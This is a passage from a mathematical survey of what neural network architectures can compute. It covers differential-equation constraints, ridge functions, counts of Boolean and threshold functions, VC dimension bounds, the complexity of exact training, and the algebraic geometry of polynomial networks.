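*On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (2026) takes a similar approach to deeper networks. It lists functions attached to the units, layer by layer, to form a Pfaffian chain, a list in which each function's partial derivatives are polynomials in the inputs, the function itself and the functions before it. If the three units in the example above are sigmoids, each adds only one unknown, its value. The total is then nine unknowns, fewer than the ten quantities formed by F and its derivatives up to order three.

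No single differential equation can hold for one-hidden-layer networks of every width. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives a theorem for networks whose activation is bounded, nonconstant and has k continuous derivatives. With enough hidden units, these networks can approximate any function with k continuous derivatives, along with those derivatives, on a closed and bounded region. If an equation of order k held for all widths, it would also hold in the limit, and therefore for every such function. The order of the equations must therefore eventually rise as the layer widens.

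### Why two waves also need an inequality

A network with inputs x and t, one hidden layer of two units and a plain sum at the output computes

F(x, t) = f(ax + bt) + g(a′x + b′t).

The first term does not change along the direction (b, −a), so the derivative b∂ₓ − a∂ₜ removes it. Likewise b′∂ₓ − a′∂ₜ removes the second term. Applying both gives

bb′ · F_xx − (ab′ + a′b) · F_xt + aa′ · F_tt = 0.

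For f(x + ct) + g(x − ct) this is the wave equation, F_tt = c² · F_xx.

If the weights are free, we know only that some constants P, Q and S, not all zero, satisfy P · F_xx + Q · F_xt + S · F_tt = 0 everywhere. Differentiating in x gives another linear equation for the same constants. Where the two are independent, they determine P, Q and S up to a common factor:

P = F_xt · F_xtt − F_tt · F_xxt
Q = F_tt · F_xxx − F_xx · F_xtt
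S = F_xx · F_xxt − F_xt · F_xxx

The ratios P : Q : S must be the same at every point, which amounts to two more equations:

P · F_xxt + Q · F_xtt + S · F_ttt = 0
P · F_xxxx + Q · F_xxxt + S · F_xxtt = 0

Substituting the formulas for P, Q and S leaves equations in F alone, one of order three and one of order four.

The functions x³ + 3xt² and x³ − 3xt² both satisfy these equations, but two units can compute only x³ + 3xt², which equals ½(x + t)³ + ½(x − t)³. The second derivatives of x³ − 3xt² are F_xx = 6x, F_xt = −6t and F_tt = −6x. Up to a factor, F_xx + F_tt = 0 is the only relation between them with constant coefficients. In a relation that comes from real weights,

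Q² − 4PS = (ab′ + a′b)² − 4aa′bb′ = (ab′ − a′b)²,

which cannot be negative. For F_xx + F_tt = 0 it is −4. Complex weights would work, because x³ − 3xt² equals ½(x + it)³ + ½(x − it)³, and so would a third hidden unit, because it also equals 2x³ − ½(x + t)³ − ½(x − t)³.

The missing condition is therefore Q² > 4PS. A smooth function that satisfies this inequality and both equations near a point has the form f(ax + bt) + g(a′x + b′t) there. These conditions exclude some degenerate functions that the network can compute, such as xt = ¼(x + t)² − ¼(x − t)², for which P, Q and S are all zero.

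Inequalities arise because the weights are real numbers, and a real polynomial does not always take every real value. For example, t² is never negative, and no polynomial equation can express that restriction.

### Sums of ridge functions

The terms f(ax + bt) are ridge functions, which have the form g(a·x) for a fixed direction a and are constant on parallel hyperplanes. They were long called plane waves, until Logan and Shepp coined the name "ridge functions" in work on computerized tomography (Ismailov 2020, *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks*). A network with one hidden layer and a plain sum at the output computes a sum of ridge functions, and the weights into the hidden layer set their directions.

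If those weights are fixed and there are two inputs, one linear equation describes the class completely. The classical result that Ismailov cites takes one directional derivative for each ridge function, chosen to remove it. A function is a sum of continuous ridge functions in the given directions exactly when the product of these derivatives, applied to it, gives zero. For example, F has the form f(x) + g(t) + h(x + t) exactly when

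∂ₓ∂ₜ(∂ₓ − ∂ₜ)F = 0, or F_xxt = F_xtt.

The derivatives here may be generalized ones, so f, g and h need not be differentiable. Linearity fails when the directions can vary, because adding two sums of two ridge functions can produce a sum of four. Eliminating the unknown directions led to the nonlinear equations and the inequality above.

Allowing rough units adds little in this setting, unlike in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Each unit receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, so a rough activation cannot encode several inputs in one number. *On the representation by bivariate ridge functions* (2016) proves that if a sum of m arbitrary ridge functions of two variables has k continuous derivatives, with k ≥ m − 2, then it is also a sum of ridge functions in the same directions that each have k continuous derivatives. The proof uses directional derivatives to remove all but two terms, then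 undoes those derivatives one at a time, recovering a smooth term at each step. For any number of variables, *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) shows that smooth ridge functions suffice up to a polynomial of degree at most m − 1.

### The conjecture that finitely many conditions suffice

Filom and colleagues conjecture that every architecture covered by their theorems has a description like the one for two waves. It would consist of finitely many polynomial equations in the derivatives, finitely many inequalities, and a requirement that certain expressions be nonzero. The architecture could compute any smooth function near a point if the function met these conditions near that point.

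They verified the conjecture for trees and for several smaller examples, including g(f(x, y), h(x, z)) with its two fourth-order equations. Trees of weighted sums can have especially simple conditions. Consider

F(x, y, z) = g(w₃f(w₁x + w₂y) + w₄z)

near a point where no first derivative of F is zero. The ratio F_y/F_x must be a constant c, and F_z/F_x must not depend on z. Conversely, if F_y/F_x = c, then F depends on x and y only through s = x + cy. If F_z/F_x is also a function m(s), integrating 1/m gives a function M(s) for which F is a function of M(s) + z alone, as the wiring requires.

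Two classical theorems help with the general case. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem implies that finitely many equations and inequalities, combined with "and" and "or", describe exactly which derivatives up to a given order an architecture can produce at a point. The Ritt–Raudenbush basis theorem implies that finitely many of the differential equations imply all the others, of every order. Neither theorem constructs the network. A function might satisfy every condition at every point but need different weights at different points, or different unit functions at different orders. For two waves, the extra equations ruled this out by keeping the ratio P : Q : S constant. Filom and colleagues left open whether equations can always rule it out.

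### Local tests, enormous equations and ReLU

As with trees, even a complete set of differential conditions would only test a function near each point. With ρ(z) again equal to e^(−1/z) for positive z and 0 otherwise, consider

F(x, y) = ρ(x + y − 1.5) + ρ(−x)

on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The first term is nonzero only where x > 0.5, and the second only where x < 0. Near every point, one unit with a smooth activation can therefore compute F. On the whole square this takes two units, because F varies in different directions on its two sides. No test that looks only at derivatives at a point can detect this.

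The equations are also too large to use in most cases. For free units that each receive n − 1 numbers, the derivatives of F first outnumber the unknowns at order n(N − 1). With ten inputs and a hundred units, that is order 990, at which F has about 2.6 × 10²³ derivatives. Sparser wiring greatly lowers the order needed. If the hundred units receive only two numbers each, order five is enough, with 3,002 derivatives and 2,000 unknowns. For one output of Petersen and Zech's small sample network, with free activations on its 11 hidden units, order seven is enough, with 119 derivatives and 117 unknowns. The theorem guarantees an equation between those derivatives, but finding it means eliminating all 117 unknowns.

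Checking an equation also requires a formula for F or extremely accurate data. Adding 10⁻⁶ · sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most a millionth, but changes its second derivative by up to 1 and its sixth by up to 10¹².

For ReLU networks, the method yields almost no constraints. Away from its corners, a piecewise linear function has zero second derivatives, so the equation F_yz · F_x = F_xz · F_y reduces to 0 = 0 there, however the network is wired. At the corners, the ordinary derivatives do not exist. The linear equations still hold with generalized derivatives; for example, |x − t| satisfies F_tt = F_xx. But most of the equations for variable weights and free units multiply derivatives together. At a corner, one factor can be concentrated on the corner while another jumps there, and such a product has no standard meaning.

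## Finite inputs: counting the functions an architecture can compute

When every input is a bit, there are no ordinary derivatives to constrain, but the number of functions from n bits to one bit is finite, 2^(2ⁿ). For some architectures, we can count exactly how many of these functions the network can compute.

### Trees whose units pass on one bit

Suppose the units in the earlier example, F(x, y, z) = g(f(x, y), z), receive and return bits. Once z is fixed, g can only copy the value of f, flip it or return a constant. So F₀(x, y) = F(x, y, 0) and F₁(x, y) = F(x, y, 1) must each be 0, 1, f or 1 − f, with the same f for both.

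- If F₀ is constant (2 choices), F₁ can be any of the 16 functions of x and y, which gives 32 functions.
- If F₀ is one of the 14 non-constant functions, F₁ must be 0, 1, F₀ or 1 − F₀, which gives 56.

The network therefore computes 88 of the 256 functions of three bits. It cannot compute the majority function, which returns 1 when at least two inputs are 1, because its F₀ is "x and y" and its F₁ is "x or y". The network is limited because f outputs only one bit. If f had four possible values, it could encode both x and y.

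Farhoodi and colleagues prove that every tree of two-input units with n inputs computes (2·6ⁿ + 8)/5 functions, whatever its shape. To see why, suppose the two subtrees below the output unit compute a and b non-constant functions. From a non-constant p on one side and q on the other, the output unit can form pq and 1 − pq, which gives 2ab functions. It can form the XOR of p and q, which gives only ab/2, because reversing both p and q changes nothing. It can also pass on p or q alone, which gives a + b. The number c of non-constant functions of the whole tree is therefore 5ab/2 + a + b, or equivalently

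1 + 5c/2 = (1 + 5a/2)(1 + 5b/2).

A single input x has two non-constant functions, x and 1 − x, so each leaf contributes a factor of 6. Solving 1 + 5c/2 = 6ⁿ for c and adding the two constants gives the formula.

Consider a tree of two-input gates that uses each of four binary inputs once, where each gate can compute any Boolean function of its two inputs. With the arrangement of inputs fixed, the tree can compute 520 of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. The four labelled inputs can be arranged in such a tree in 15 ways, so all these trees together compute at most 15 × 520 = 7,800 functions.

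The same paper gives a membership test, which turns out to be the differential equation for smooth trees. Every function of n bits is a polynomial modulo 2 in which no variable is squared. Majority, for example, is xy + yz + zx. A tree can compute a function exactly when this polynomial satisfies

F_yz · F_x = F_xz · F_y

for every three inputs of which a subtree contains x and y but not z. The derivatives follow the usual rules with coefficients modulo 2, and the two sides must agree as polynomials, so w² and w count as different. F_x is 1 exactly where flipping x changes F. For majority, F_x = y + z, F_y = x + z and F_xz = F_yz = 1, so the equation would require y + z = x + z. Unlike the smooth version, this test needs no condition that derivatives be non-zero, and it settles the question for all inputs at once.

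### Counting the functions of one threshold unit

A single threshold unit computes the majority of three bits by checking whether x + y + z ≥ 1.5. It cannot compute their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, because fixing z = 0 would leave XOR. The tree can compute parity with two XOR units, so neither class contains the other.

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the counts for a threshold unit under *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. The last column below shows an upper bound from a geometric argument.

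| Inputs | All functions | One tree of two-input units | One threshold unit | Upper bound for the threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 88 | 104 | 128 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 520 | 1,882 | 3,882 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 3,112 | 94,572 | 412,736 |

Several mathematicians found the bound in the early 1960s, and it now usually goes under the name of Thomas Cover. The argument swaps the roles of inputs and weights. The n weights and the bias of a unit are a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each input x cuts this space along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. On one side the unit returns 1 for that input, and on the other it returns 0. Two choices of weights in the same region therefore compute the same function, and we only have to count regions. (Weights that lie on a hyperplane add no functions, since a tiny increase in b moves them off it without changing any output.)

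Suppose m − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add another. It splits exactly those regions that it passes through. There are as many of these as there are pieces into which the old hyperplanes cut the new one, which has one dimension fewer. Repeating this count shows that m inputs allow at most

2 · [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)]

functions. The bound is exact for points in general position, meaning that no hyperplane in the input space contains more than n of them. For 2(n + 1) such points, a threshold unit can produce exactly half of all labellings. The corners of a cube are not in general position, since each face contains four of them, so for three inputs the true count is 104 and not 128.

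For large n, the bound is nearly exact even when the inputs are bits. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proves that the number of threshold functions is 2 · C(2ⁿ − 1, n), up to a relative error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. Earlier estimates were uncertain by an exponentially large factor. Xie also records a proof by ChatGPT of the same formula with a less precise error term. The formula is inaccurate for small n. At nine inputs, the true count is only about 1% of the formula's value.

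The base-2 logarithm of the count is roughly n², so specifying one threshold function takes about n² bits, while specifying an arbitrary function takes 2ⁿ. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) extends this measure to layered threshold networks. A unit with n ≥ 4 inputs that receives only s different signals can compute at most 2^(n·log₂ s) functions of them. The sum of these exponents over all units is an upper bound on the bits needed to specify the whole network's function. With 20 inputs, m ≥ 20 hidden units and one output, the hidden units contribute 400m bits and the output unit 20m, for a total of 420m. An arbitrary function of 20 bits takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits to specify, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2,497 hidden units to compute every such function.

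Baldi and Vershynin prove that their bound gives the right order of magnitude for any number of layers, under mild conditions on the layer sizes. A layer of j units can pass on at most 2^j different signals, so a narrow layer reduces what every later layer can contribute. A fixed number of units therefore computes fewer functions in total when spread over more layers, though a deep network may still compute particular functions that a shallow one of the same size cannot.

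### Minsky and Papert's limited perceptrons

The first layer of Minsky and Papert's perceptrons can have any number of units, and each may compute any yes/no function of the inputs it receives. A single threshold unit then combines their outputs. The only limit is on how many inputs each first-layer unit receives, or on how large an area of a picture those inputs can come from.

They proved that such a perceptron can compute the parity of n bits only if some first-layer unit receives all n of them. The proof uses symmetry:

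1. Suppose each first-layer unit receives at most k bits. Any function of k bits is an ordinary polynomial of degree at most k in them, so the weighted sum at the output is a polynomial P(x₁, …, xₙ) of degree at most k. It is non-negative when the number of ones is odd and negative when it is even. By raising the bias slightly, we can make it strictly positive in the odd case.
2. Reordering the inputs does not change their parity. So P still has the right sign after any reordering, and the average of P over all reorderings has it too.
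3. This average depends only on the number s of ones. A product of j different inputs averages to C(s, j)/C(n, j), which is a polynomial of degree j in s. The whole average is therefore a polynomial q(s) of degree at most k.
4. The values q(0), q(1), …, q(n) alternate in sign, so q has at least n roots. A non-zero polynomial with n roots has degree at least n, and hence k ≥ n.

Adding first-layer units does not help, because the proof holds for any number of them. If each unit may receive every input, n ordinary threshold units are enough. Let hⱼ be 1 when at least j inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … is 1 for odd parity and 0 for even. Adding depth also works, since a tree of XOR units with at most two inputs each can compute the parity of any number of bits.

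The network cannot compute connectedness, which is whether all the black pixels of a picture form one piece, if each first-layer unit receives only pixels from a small area. An example is a picture of three long parallel lines in which the middle line is joined at each end to either the top or the bottom line. The figure is connected if the two ends use different joins, but if they use the same join, one line is separate from the other two.

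If the lines are long enough, no unit receives pixels from both ends. The weighted sum is then a constant plus a term L for the left end and a term R for the right. We can absorb the constant into L and write t for a join to the top and b for a join to the bottom. A correct perceptron would need L(t) + R(b) and L(b) + R(t) to be at least 0, and L(t) + R(t) and L(b) + R(b) to be negative. These are the XOR inequalities, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs, and they contradict each other in the same way. Minsky and Papert also showed that a perceptron still fails on large enough pictures when each unit can receive a fixed number of pixels from anywhere in the picture.

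### VC dimension

With real-valued inputs there are infinitely many yes/no functions, but we can still count the ways a class's functions label a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every way of labelling them 0 or 1. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the VC dimension is d, then every set of d + 1 points has at least one labelling that no function in the class produces.

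Cover's count gives the VC dimension of a threshold unit with n inputs. The unit can produce all 2ⁿ⁺¹ labellings of n + 1 points in general position, but at most 2ⁿ⁺² − 2 of the 2ⁿ⁺² labellings of any n + 2 points, so its VC dimension is n + 1.

A ReLU network can label each input by the sign of its output. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) show in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that such a network, with W weights and biases and k hidden layers, has VC dimension at most of order Wk · log W. They also construct networks that reach order Wk · log(W/k), provided W is sufficiently large compared with k. Extra layers therefore raise the limit for ReLU networks, whereas the largest VC dimension for networks of threshold units is of order W · log W at any depth.

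The proof of the upper bound fixes m inputs and treats the weights as variables, as Cover's argument does. In the first layer, the weighted sum of each unit at each input is an affine function of the weights. The signs of these sums divide the space of weights into regions. For each input, a first-layer ReLU unit either outputs zero throughout a region or passes its sum on unchanged throughout it. Within a region, the sums in the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree at most 2 in the weights, and their signs divide the region further. Each later layer raises the bound on the degree by one.

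A theorem of Hugh Warren limits the number of regions at each step. It shows that r polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with r ≥ v, have at most

2 · (2erD/v)^v

different patterns of signs. Multiplying these limits over all layers gives a total that grows like a power of m, with an exponent of at most (k + 1)W. Shattering m points takes 2ᵐ patterns, and 2ᵐ eventually outgrows any power of m. Petersen and Zech's sample network, cut down to one output, has 52 weights and biases. The explicit form of the bound puts its VC dimension at no more than about 1,600, so for any larger set of points in three-dimensional space, some labelling is beyond it.

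The networks that nearly reach the upper bound store labels in the binary digits of their weights. Each point corresponds to a cell in a table, and a single weight holds the labels for a whole row. One group of inputs identifies the row and another identifies the column. The first layer selects the weight for the row, and the remaining layers extract its digits until they reach the right column. Bartlett and colleagues gain the extra logarithm by extracting several digits at once instead of one at a time, as earlier constructions did.

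These bounds are still standard, and *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) relies on them for piecewise linear networks. It also cites an old example in which the number of weights sets no limit. With a single weight a, the sign of sin(ax) can give the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵐ any binary labels, however large m is. To do this, let a be π times the number between 0 and 1 whose first m binary digits are the desired labels, followed by a final 1. Then sin(a·2ʲ) is positive if the j-th digit is 0 and negative if it is 1.

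Similarly, *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) builds a discontinuous activation that gives networks with d inputs and d + 1 hidden units infinite VC dimension. A fixed architecture has finite VC dimension when its activations are built from polynomials. Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, study classes of yes/no functions defined by polynomial equations and their negations, over fields such as the complex numbers. They bound the VC dimension by the dimension of the parameter space, up to logarithmic factors that depend on the degrees of the equations.

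### Deciding whether an architecture can fit given data

VC dimension shows that some labellings are impossible, but not which ones. Deciding whether any weights exactly reproduce a particular list of inputs and desired outputs is a separate problem. For one threshold unit, it is a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves quickly. For two hidden threshold units and a threshold output, it is already NP-complete. Blum and Rivest proved this, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts their result. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length.

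For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the difficulty depends on the number of outputs. With one output, we can guess which data points switch each hidden unit on and whether its outgoing weight is positive or negative. Rescaling the unit makes that outgoing weight 1 or −1, so the remaining conditions are linear in the unknown weights. Linear programming can then check the guess, so the problem is in NP. With two outputs, rescaling can fix only one of each unit's two outgoing weights. The other still multiplies the unknown incoming weights, so the conditions are no longer linear.

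Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) prove in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that exact fitting is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), even for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected hidden layer of ReLU units. ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

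Completeness means that we can write any fitting problem as a polynomial system and can turn any polynomial system, in polynomial time, into a data set that the network can fit exactly if and only if the system has a solution. In the construction by Bertschinger and colleagues, groups of data points fix the shape of the network's function except for the slope of one piece, which represents a real variable. Where the strips for several variables cross, another data point forces a linear relation between the variables, such as X + Y = Z. Encoding the equation XY = 1 uses both of the network's outputs, whose graphs must share most of their creases because the same hidden units produce them.

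The construction also shows that fitting whole-number data exactly can require irrational weights. For every algebraic number, such as √2, some data set has an exact fit using that number but none with weights from a number system that lacks it. A computer that stores weights as fractions therefore cannot exactly fit the √2 data set.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow had already proved ∃ℝ-completeness in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), but only for networks whose connections were chosen to make the problem hard. They conjectured that full connectivity would not make it easier, and Bertschinger and colleagues confirmed this for ReLU. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether any algorithm can decide the problem for activations that involve exponentials, such as the sigmoid.

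The ∃ℝ-completeness proof by Bertschinger and colleagues needs a hidden layer that grows with the data, though not too fast, because a layer with more units than data points can fit any data in which no input has two different outputs. For a fixed ReLU architecture with a fixed number of inputs, the number of sign patterns grows only polynomially with the number of data points. An algorithm can therefore try them all in polynomial time, although the exponent rises with the number of weights.

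The problem generally remains hard when the fit need not be exact. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best fit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for ReLU networks with no hidden units. By contrast, fitting a single ReLU unit exactly is another linear program. Choosing the architecture is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of units is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

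Limiting the precision of the weights does change how hard training is. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) allow only weights that are fractions of bounded length, and ask whether any such weights keep the total error below a given level. For ReLU networks of any depth, this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed set of weights by evaluating the network, which is quick. With a polynomial activation of degree two or more, each layer can double the number of digits, so after a hundred layers a number may be far too long to write down. For deep networks of this kind, they prove that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, though their proof uses a specially designed measure of error.

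## Polynomial activations: function classes defined by polynomial equations

Polynomial activations can make a deep network expensive to evaluate exactly, but they make its function class easier to describe. Such a network computes a polynomial, and the coefficients of that polynomial determine the function completely. Suppose each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power r, and there are no biases. With k hidden layers, every term of the output has degree rᵏ. There are C(n + D − 1, D) monomials of degree D in n variables, so the function is a point in a space with that many dimensions. For example, one hidden layer of squaring units with inputs x, y and z always computes something of the form

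ax² + by² + cz² + dxy + exz + fyz,

so six numbers specify the function, however many hidden units there are. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, point out that only polynomial activations confine the functions to a finite-dimensional space, which follows from the theorem of Leshno and colleagues.

Each coefficient of the output is a polynomial in the weights. For example, a single squaring unit with inputs x and y computes v(sx + ty)² = ax² + dxy + by², where a = vs², b = vt² and d = 2vst. These coefficients satisfy d² = 4ab, and any a, b and d that satisfy this equation come from some choice of weights. If we fix the output weight v at 1, the coefficients must also satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the set of functions that any polynomial architecture can compute can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities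 in the coefficients. In *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) propose the name "neuroalgebraic geometry" for the study of these sets.

The neurovariety is the smallest set defined by polynomial equations that contains the function class. It can be larger than the class, but it always has the same dimension. For example, with v fixed at 1, the class is the half of the cone d² = 4ab where a and b are non-negative, and the neurovariety is the whole cone. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) began the study of these varieties for deep networks and proposed their dimension as a measure of what an architecture can compute.

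To find the dimension of the function class, researchers pick random weights and compute the matrix of derivatives of the output polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the weights can move the function. For polynomial activations, the rank equals the dimension at almost all weights, whereas for ReLU networks it can vary from one region of weights to another.

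### Linear networks and rank

The simplest activation is the first power, which leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The network then computes the product of its weight matrices. Let m be the size of its smallest layer, counting inputs and outputs. The product has rank at most m, because everything passes through m numbers. Conversely, the network can compute every matrix of rank at most m, because such a matrix factors through m numbers and the other layers can copy them. A matrix has rank at most m exactly when every determinant formed from m + 1 of its rows and m + 1 of its columns is zero, so equations define the class without any inequalities.

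With n inputs and p outputs, the class has dimension m(n + p − m). The architecture (4, 2, 3), with four inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, has 14 weights, but its class has dimension 10 in the 12-dimensional space of 3 × 4 matrices. The dimension is four less than the number of weights because we can multiply the first weight matrix by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the product. Adding hidden layers of two or more units would not change the class.

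### Two squaring units and a lost dimension

Now consider (3, 2, 1) with squaring units. It computes v₁p² + v₂q², where p and q are weighted sums of x, y and z. Every quadratic form corresponds to a symmetric matrix, with a, b and c on the diagonal and d/2, e/2 and f/2 off it. A single square has a matrix of rank one, so the network's functions have rank at most 2. Conversely, the spectral theorem writes every symmetric matrix of rank at most 2 as a combination of two squares. The class is therefore exactly the set of quadratic forms whose determinant is zero:

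4abc + def − af² − be² − cd² = 0.

The function xy + yz satisfies this equation, and the network can compute it as ¼(x + y + z)² − ¼(x − y + z)². For xy + yz + zx the left side is 1, so the network cannot compute it. With a third hidden unit, the network can compute it as ¼(x + y + 2z)² − ¼(x − y)² − z².

Counting weights overestimates the dimension here. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α² (rather than α, as for ReLU) leaves the function unchanged, so one weight per hidden unit is redundant. That leaves six of the network's eight weights, the same as the number of coefficients, but the determinant equation reduces the dimension to five.

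The sixth is lost because the hidden units can rotate into each other. If both output weights are 1, then

p² + q² = (p cos θ + q sin θ)² + (q cos θ − p sin θ)²

for every angle θ. Both sides are networks of the same architecture, and varying θ changes the incoming weights in a way that rescaling cannot. If the output weights are 1 and −1, hyperbolic functions do the same job:

p² − q² = (p cosh t + q sinh t)² − (p sinh t + q cosh t)².

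So the dimension is 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. With m squaring units and at least m inputs, every pair of units can rotate in this way, which removes m(m − 1)/2 dimensions. Five units with ten inputs have 55 weights. Rescaling makes five of them redundant and rotation makes ten redundant, so the dimension is 40.

A second output removes this freedom. Suppose the outputs are p² + q² and p² − q². Rotating p and q preserves the first output but introduces the product of the two new sums into the second, and no combination of their squares can produce that product. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses the architecture (3, 2, 2) as its running example. For almost all weights, the network's function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling, so the function class has dimension 10 − 2 = 8.

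The expected dimension of an architecture is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, or the dimension of the whole space of polynomials, whichever is smaller. An architecture is defective if its actual dimension is lower than expected, and filling if its neurovariety is the whole space. The architecture (3, 2, 1) is defective when the activation is squaring. When the activation is cubing, it has the expected dimension of six, in a ten-dimensional space.

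### Sums of higher powers

A network with one hidden layer and one output computes a sum v₁p₁ʳ + … + vₘpₘʳ of powers of linear forms. The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem of 1995 gives the dimension in every case. With n inputs and r ≥ 2, it is the smaller of nm and C(n + r − 1, r), except for squares with 2 ≤ m ≤ n − 1 and four other cases. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties*, list them:

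| Inputs | Power | Hidden units | Expected dimension | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 35 | 34 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 35 | 34 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 70 | 69 |

A short argument explains the first row. Applying a combination of the six second derivatives in x, y and z, with constant coefficients, to p⁴ gives p² times a number that depends linearly on the six coefficients. Requiring this number to be zero for all five hidden units gives five linear equations in six unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution. The network's output therefore satisfies a second-order differential equation with constant coefficients, much as the sum of two waves did earlier, so its six second derivatives are linearly dependent. Each derivative is a quadratic form with six coefficients, so the 6 × 6 determinant of their coefficients must be zero. The same argument works for the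 other two rows with fourth powers.

The determinant is not zero for (x² + y² + z²)², so five fourth-power units cannot compute this polynomial. A network with two hidden layers of squaring units can compute it with only four units. Three units in the first layer square the inputs, and one in the second squares the sum of their outputs.

Even a filling architecture may not be able to compute every polynomial in its space. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, cite the example of (2, 2, 1) with cubes. This architecture is filling because its function class has dimension four, and homogeneous polynomials of degree three in x and y have four coefficients. Its output is v₁p³ + v₂q³, where p and q are linear in x and y. Unless this output is zero everywhere, it is zero along exactly one line through the origin, because a real number has one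 real cube root. The polynomial x³ − 3xy² is zero along three lines, and so are all homogeneous cubics with nearly the same coefficients, so the class misses a region of the space. It also misses some limits of its own members, such as x²y, which is zero along two lines.

Kileel and colleagues prove that doubling the width of every hidden layer solves this problem for any filling architecture. The class of a filling architecture contains a ball around some polynomial P. For any target F, both P and P + εF lie in this ball if ε is small enough. Two copies of the network side by side can compute P and P + εF, and the output unit can subtract the first from the second and divide by ε to get F.

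### Dimension and identifiability of deep networks

In deeper networks, later units raise polynomials to a power. Rescaling still makes one weight per hidden unit redundant, so the dimension of the function class is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Kileel and colleagues expected every architecture with at least two units in each hidden layer to reach this bound once the power is high enough, and they proved it assuming an algebraic conjecture.

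An architecture reaches the bound exactly when it is finitely identifiable, meaning that for almost all weights, only finitely many other choices of weights give the same function, not counting those that differ only by reordering and rescaling. If there are no others, the architecture is globally identifiable.

Usevich and colleagues reduce finite identifiability of a deep network to that of networks with one hidden layer. They cut the network into overlapping blocks, each made of one hidden layer and the layers on either side of it. In each block they replace the size of the first layer by the smallest layer size up to that point. If all these small architectures are finitely identifiable, so is the deep network. For a block (n, m, p) with n and m at least 2, it is enough that

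r ≥ (2m − min(m, p)) / (min(m, n) − 1).

This has two main consequences for networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer:

- If the layers never get wider from the inputs to the last hidden layer, any powers of two or more are enough when there are at least two outputs. With one output, the last hidden layer needs a power of at least three, because squares could rotate.
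- For any other widths, it is enough that each hidden layer of m units uses a power of at least 2m − 1. An earlier proof needed powers that grew with the square of the width.

Adding biases changes the result only slightly. Biases can be replaced by a constant input, but each hidden layer then needs an extra unit to pass that input on, which raises the bound for arbitrary widths to 2m + 1.

Massarenti and Mella prove the dimension result for powers of at least 2m − 1 in a more direct way. Suppose the last hidden layer receives p₁, …, pₘ, and a small change of weights leaves v₁p₁ʳ + … + vₘpₘʳ unchanged to first order. Writing primes for rates of change, we have

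p₁ʳ⁻¹(v₁′p₁ + rv₁p₁′) + … + pₘʳ⁻¹(vₘ′pₘ + rvₘpₘ′) = 0.

When r ≥ 2m − 1, the terms are independent for almost all weights, so every bracket must be zero. Each pᵢ′ is then a multiple of pᵢ, which is a rescaling. Repeating this argument layer by layer back to the inputs shows that only rescalings leave the function unchanged. With two squares and output weights of 1, the equation also has the solution p₁′ = p₂ and p₂′ = −p₁, which is the rotation.

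Under the same conditions, Massarenti and Mella also prove global identifiability for networks with at least two outputs. Usevich and colleagues conjecture it for every deep network that passes their block test, including those with one output. Particular functions can still be exceptions. For example, a (2, 2, 2, 2) network of squaring units can compute the pair (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² in two ways. The first is to square x and y, then square the sum and difference of the results. The second is to compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², combine them into x² + y² and 2xy, square both, and obtain the second output by subtraction.

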